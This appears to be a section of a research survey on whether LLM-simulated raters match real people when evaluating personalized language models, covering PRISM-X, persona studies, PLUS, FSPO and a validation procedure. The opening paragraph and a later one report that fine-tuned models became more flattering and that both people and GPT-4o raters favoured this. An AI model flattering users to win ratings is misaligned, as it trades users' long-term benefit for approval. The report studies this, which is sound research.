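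The responses people prefer after a few minutes may not be the ones that benefit them over months. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning made models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after adjustment for length. Longer studies also need a non-personalized comparison. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization, although personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

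## How far simulated raters match the people they stand for

A simulated rater can match people on average, by ranking methods as people would, or individually, by making the same choices as a particular person. Matching the average doesn't guarantee matching individuals. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B. A simulator that picks A for a random 60% of people gets the average exactly right, but it matches only 52% of individual choices (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), fewer than the 60% it would match by always picking A.

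Simulated raters that match real people only on average may be enough for comparing two general-purpose chatbots, but a test of personalization depends on how individuals differ. If the simulated raters choose at random, a personalized model has nothing to learn and will show no gain, however good the method is. If they follow stereotypes, the model can learn those and show a large gain that wouldn't appear with real people.

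Some simulated raters, such as PersonalLLM's mixtures of reward models, don't stand for particular people, so we can't check their choices against those of a specific person. But these raters should still differ from one another about as much as people do, and in similar ways.

### The simulated half of PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues tested both kinds of match by repeating the PRISM-X experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each participant, GPT-4o received their demographic details, their description of their own values and their statement of how an AI should behave. There were two main conditions:

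- **Sim-Judgement:** GPT-4o read the participant's own conversations with the four models and ranked the models.
- **Sim-Dynamic:** GPT-4o received the same instructions about topics as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

Sim-Judgement is the easier task because the conversations show what the participant asked and how they replied. The comparison covers 1,855 sets of four conversations from 497 people.

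Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall strength from all the human rankings, and again from all the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 in Sim-Judgement and 0.98 in Sim-Dynamic. Such high correlations were easier to reach because there were only four models and people clearly preferred two of them to the other two.

The individual rankings matched much less closely. The table also converts Kendall's tau into the share of the six model pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

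| Compared with the participant's ranking | Tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| Sim-Judgement | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Sim-Dynamic | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The top row measures how well people's ratings agreed with their own rankings of the same conversations. They gave both in one sitting, so the row doesn't measure consistency over time, and people who returned days later might agree with themselves less.

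A simulator can beat random ranking by knowing only what people generally like. A harder baseline is to rank the models in the average human order for everyone: personalized, pooled, original, prompted. We can estimate its score from how often participants ranked each model first, if the same proportions hold for the lower places. It would order about 61% of pairs correctly, for a tau of about 0.22, and match a participant's first choice about a third of the time. Sim-Judgement therefore did no better on tau than a fixed ranking that ignores the participant, and Sim-Dynamic did worse.

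The simulators' rankings reflected more than the average human preferences. If they had drawn each ranking at random in the human proportions, tau would have been only about 0.06. Sim-Judgement also named the right favorite more often than the fixed ranking would. But some of this success may come from the conversations rather than the profile, because one model may have given better answers in them. Giving GPT-4o another participant's profile with the same conversations would show how much the profile contributed.

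Sim-Judgement also reversed the order of the top two models, placing the pooled model above the personalized one. Chance could explain the reversal, since people ranked the personalized model higher only 51% of the time. But this comparison matters most for personalization, and a researcher who relied on Sim-Judgement would have concluded that learning from individuals made the model slightly worse.

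### Why the averages matched better than the individuals

Much of the individual error came from the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so each position should have held the favorite 25% of the time. For people, each position held it between 23% and 29% of the time. Sim-Judgement ranked the model in the first position best 34% of the time and the one in the last position 15% of the time. For Sim-Dynamic, these rates were 45% and 7%. Randomizing the order makes this bias cancel out in the averages, but the bias still adds error to every individual ranking. Researchers could reduce it by running each simulated judgment in several orders and averaging the results.

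GPT-4o and the participants also both tended to prefer longer, more specific and more flattering responses, to about the same degree. The fine-tuned models' responses had more of all three qualities, which probably explains how the simulators could rank these models above the others with little information about each person.

The simulated users also talked about a narrower range of topics than real people did. They favored long-running policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Each real person's conversations varied more from one kind of topic to another, and real people also differed more from each other. The difference between real and simulated users was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations were the most varied and the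 simulated ones were all very similar.

Simulated users may also make a person's tastes too easy to infer from conversation, because they repeat more of the profile word for word than people do. A language model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Simulated users averaged 3.6 for this kind of repetition, compared with 1.4 for people. They also scored lower for natural writing, averaging 2.3 compared with 7.3 for people.

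The models being tested also gave simulated users more flattering, more specific and more opinionated responses than they gave real users. A simulation can therefore misjudge a model partly because it draws out responses that real users wouldn't see.

### What a written description adds

Language models are good at applying a written description of someone's preferences. In *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues found that GPT-4 largely agreed with the majority answer of three people acting out the same persona, though taking the majority removes some of the differences between individuals. For *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model and human annotators scored pairs of responses against a user's written criteria. They favored the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs and opposite responses in only nine. But in both studies, the model and the people worked from the same description, and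 the person described, if there was one, never chose between the responses.

Predicting people's own answers is harder. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found that language models given a persona showed low and inconsistent agreement with the real answers. When the models could state how certain they were, agreement rose above 80% on the high-certainty cases in tasks with two options, and on those cases the models did better than people who were also judging on someone else's behalf. Stated certainty is therefore useful for deciding which simulated choices to trust. But a benchmark that keeps only the high-certainty choices will contain mostly preferences that are easy to guess from a description, and will leave out tastes that only a person's earlier choices could reveal.

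Describing people to a model in more detail doesn't necessarily bring its simulated choices closer to theirs. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, simulated 29 real studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs. GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of 78 tasks when it was given detailed descriptions of the participants, and in 46% when the descriptions were generic. The newer GPT-5.2 was not significantly better than GPT-4.1.

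These descriptions covered a whole audience, and GPT-4.1 produced 20 people's choices at a time. When the researchers had it simulate one person at a time, the results differed from people's in 91% of tasks, because most of the simulated individuals chose the same design. The study compares overall choices rather than individuals' choices, and it concerns images rather than chatbot responses, but it suggests that simulated raters with separate profiles may still differ from one another less than people do.

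*MatrAIx* (2026) found that persona agents run on GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not even report their persona's age group reliably. Their answers matched the persona about 16–17% of the time, no better than guessing. When different models acted as the same persona, two models gave the same answer at least half the time on many questions. On most of these questions, however, their agreement was barely above chance after correction for each model's usual answers, which means the models agreed because they gave most personas the same answer. Personas did have some consistent effects. In one task, all three models tested put four groups with different levels of trust in the same order.

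### Real and synthetic conversations

Many systems infer a person's traits from past conversations instead of starting with a profile. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares this process on real and synthetic data. A language model listed the traits of 47 real users and 30 users from three synthetic datasets, and three hired annotators checked the results. They found problems with an additional 22% of the traits inferred from real conversations.

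Over half of the doubtful traits were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In other cases, the model treated the content of a task, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter, as a fact about the user. A method tested only on synthetic conversations would seem better at understanding users than it is.

Annotators and language models decided which traits should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator selected about 20% of the traits, while the models selected 40–60%. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.43 between annotators and 0.60 between models, but was only 0.30 between annotators and models. Language models can share the same mistakes, so checking one simulated rater against another is poor validation.

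These annotators, not the users, also judged that over half of the personalized responses were no better than generic ones, even though the models used only traits that most annotators had judged relevant. An outsider can tell whether a conversation supports the claim that someone is learning French, but can only guess whether that person would like an answer that mentions it. The study is good evidence that inferred traits are often wrong, but weaker evidence about how satisfied the users would have been.

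The researchers also trained small reward models to predict the annotators' ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. Individual annotators' ratings correlated at just 0.325 with each other, but averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise. A standard formula implies that a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would correlate at about 0.77 with the average. The reward models fell well short of that, perhaps because they had only about 1,100 judgments to learn from.

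### Training on simulated raters and testing on people

Simulated raters may still be useful for training. For FSPO, Singh and colleagues borrowed domain randomization from robotics, which means training in many varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. This doesn't require any simulated rater to match a particular person.

Fifty people, recruited to be evenly spread across genders and continents, tested the personalized model. Each person first chose between pairs of responses, and the model adapted to those choices. They then compared its responses with a baseline's on 11 new questions. People preferred the personalized model 68.2% of the time over the original language model and 72.3% of the time over a model trained to imitate responses from the synthetic data.

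The preference is unlikely to be a fluke. Even if we counted each person as a single observation, 34 of 50 would favor one side by chance less than 1% of the time. So training on simulated raters produced a model that real people liked better. This evidence is valuable because most studies of personalization with simulated raters never test the result on people.

The test with people doesn't show that they liked the model because it adapted to them, since it had no baseline trained on everyone's simulated preferences without information about the individual. The evaluation with simulated raters seems to have included such a baseline. If that baseline had done as well with people, it would have explained the whole 68.2% without any adaptation to the individual. A wrong-rater control would have tested the effect of adaptation even more directly.

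*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, which learns to write a summary of each user that helps a reward model predict their choices. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved accuracy by 11–77% over a standard reward model, and by 25% over the best earlier personalized method with new users and topics. GPT-4o's responses won 72% of comparisons when it was given the summaries, against 28% for GPT-4o without them.

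Kirk and colleagues say PLUS transfers strongly to PRISM, which would be evidence from real people's choices. But the largest improvement, 77%, can't come from data like PRISM. It must be a relative improvement, and because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the standard model must have scored 56% or less. Pooled models usually score above 60% on PRISM. The 77% probably comes from data whose raters disagree about most pairs, as simulated raters often do.

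### What trained simulators change

Kirk and colleagues point out that giving GPT-4o a profile is a common but fairly simple method, so their results don't show how good simulated raters can become. They mention several newer approaches. HumanLM (2026) uses reinforcement learning to match a simulator's description of a user's state of mind to what real users do. Another method trains over whole conversations to keep the persona from drifting. DeepPersona writes much fuller profiles, averaging hundreds of attributes.

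These methods address faults such as inconsistent personas and profiles with too little detail. But a simulator could write exactly like someone and still choose responses that person wouldn't, so researchers need to test its choices separately.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* suggests that training on human judgments can correct a mistake all the models shared, selecting too many traits as relevant. At first, a model with 4 billion parameters selected far too many, and only 27% of its selections matched the annotators' majority view. After reinforcement learning on human labels, 61% did, compared with 37% for the best of five larger models without such training. Predicting which responses people will like seems harder, since the trained reward models had weak results.

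A simulator that predicts a particular person's choices is itself a personalized reward model, so even a well-trained one needs the same kind of test, on choices that its developers didn't use to build it. If personalized models predict only about two thirds of PRISM participants' choices, we shouldn't assume that a simulator with similar information does much better. Using the simulator to evaluate such a model could also hide mistakes that both make.

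### How to validate a simulated rater

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows why it is unreliable to ask people whether a simulated rater represents them well. Twelve people in the UK helped to build agents that represented their views on home energy. They corrected their agent's description of them, tried the agent on example questions and refined it when it answered wrongly. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

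The people and the agents answered new questions separately, and their agreement ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did, and the agents' answers varied less than the people's. The agents did best on questions where most people agreed with each other. During the interviews, some participants had changed their view after reading the agent's answer. The study had 12 participants and covered an unfamiliar subject, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it gives good reason to collect people's choices before they see the simulated ones.

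A more reliable procedure is as follows:

1. **Decide whom the rater stands for.** It could be a particular person or a typical member of some population. The checklist in *Whose Personae?* also covers where the persona data came from and how closely the test resembles real use.
2. **Collect choices from real people in that population.** Use the kinds of prompts and responses that the simulated raters will judge. Repeat some pairs a few days later to measure how consistent people are.
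3. **Build the simulated raters without the test choices.** Finish adjusting the instructions on a different group of people.
4. **Have the simulated raters judge the same pairs.** Show each pair in both orders and record how often the choice changes.
5. **Swap the profiles.** Have the simulator judge each person's pairs again with another person's profile and with no profile.
6. **Compare the variation.** Check whether simulated raters disagree with each other, and with their own earlier choices, as often as people do.
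7. **Repeat a small part of the main experiment with people.** Check that the personalization gain has the same sign and a similar size.

Suppose 200 people each judge 20 pairs, with these results:

| Prediction | Matches the person's choice |
|---|---|
| The person's own choice, days later | 68% |
| The choice of most other people | 65% |
| Simulated rater with the person's profile | 66% |
| Simulated rater with another person's profile | 64% |
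| Simulated rater with no profile | 64% |

The simulated rater matches the person's choice 66% of the time, close to the 68% match between the person's own repeated choices. Giving it the person's profile adds only 2 points, and predicting the majority choice does nearly as well without any simulation. A simulated rater could do much better, because a 68% match between repeated choices implies a ceiling of about 80%.

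With 200 people, the uncertainty in the 2-point difference would be about 1.5 points either way, so a much smaller study could easily miss it. This simulated rater might be good enough for comparing general-purpose models, but it would be a poor test of personalization because its choices depend so little on whom it represents.

The results apply only to the conditions tested. A simulated rater that passes a test on travel questions may fail one on politics, and one that judges older models' responses well may favor a newer model's style. Researchers should repeat at least the profile swap whenever they change the topics, the models that write the responses, or the model that plays the rater.
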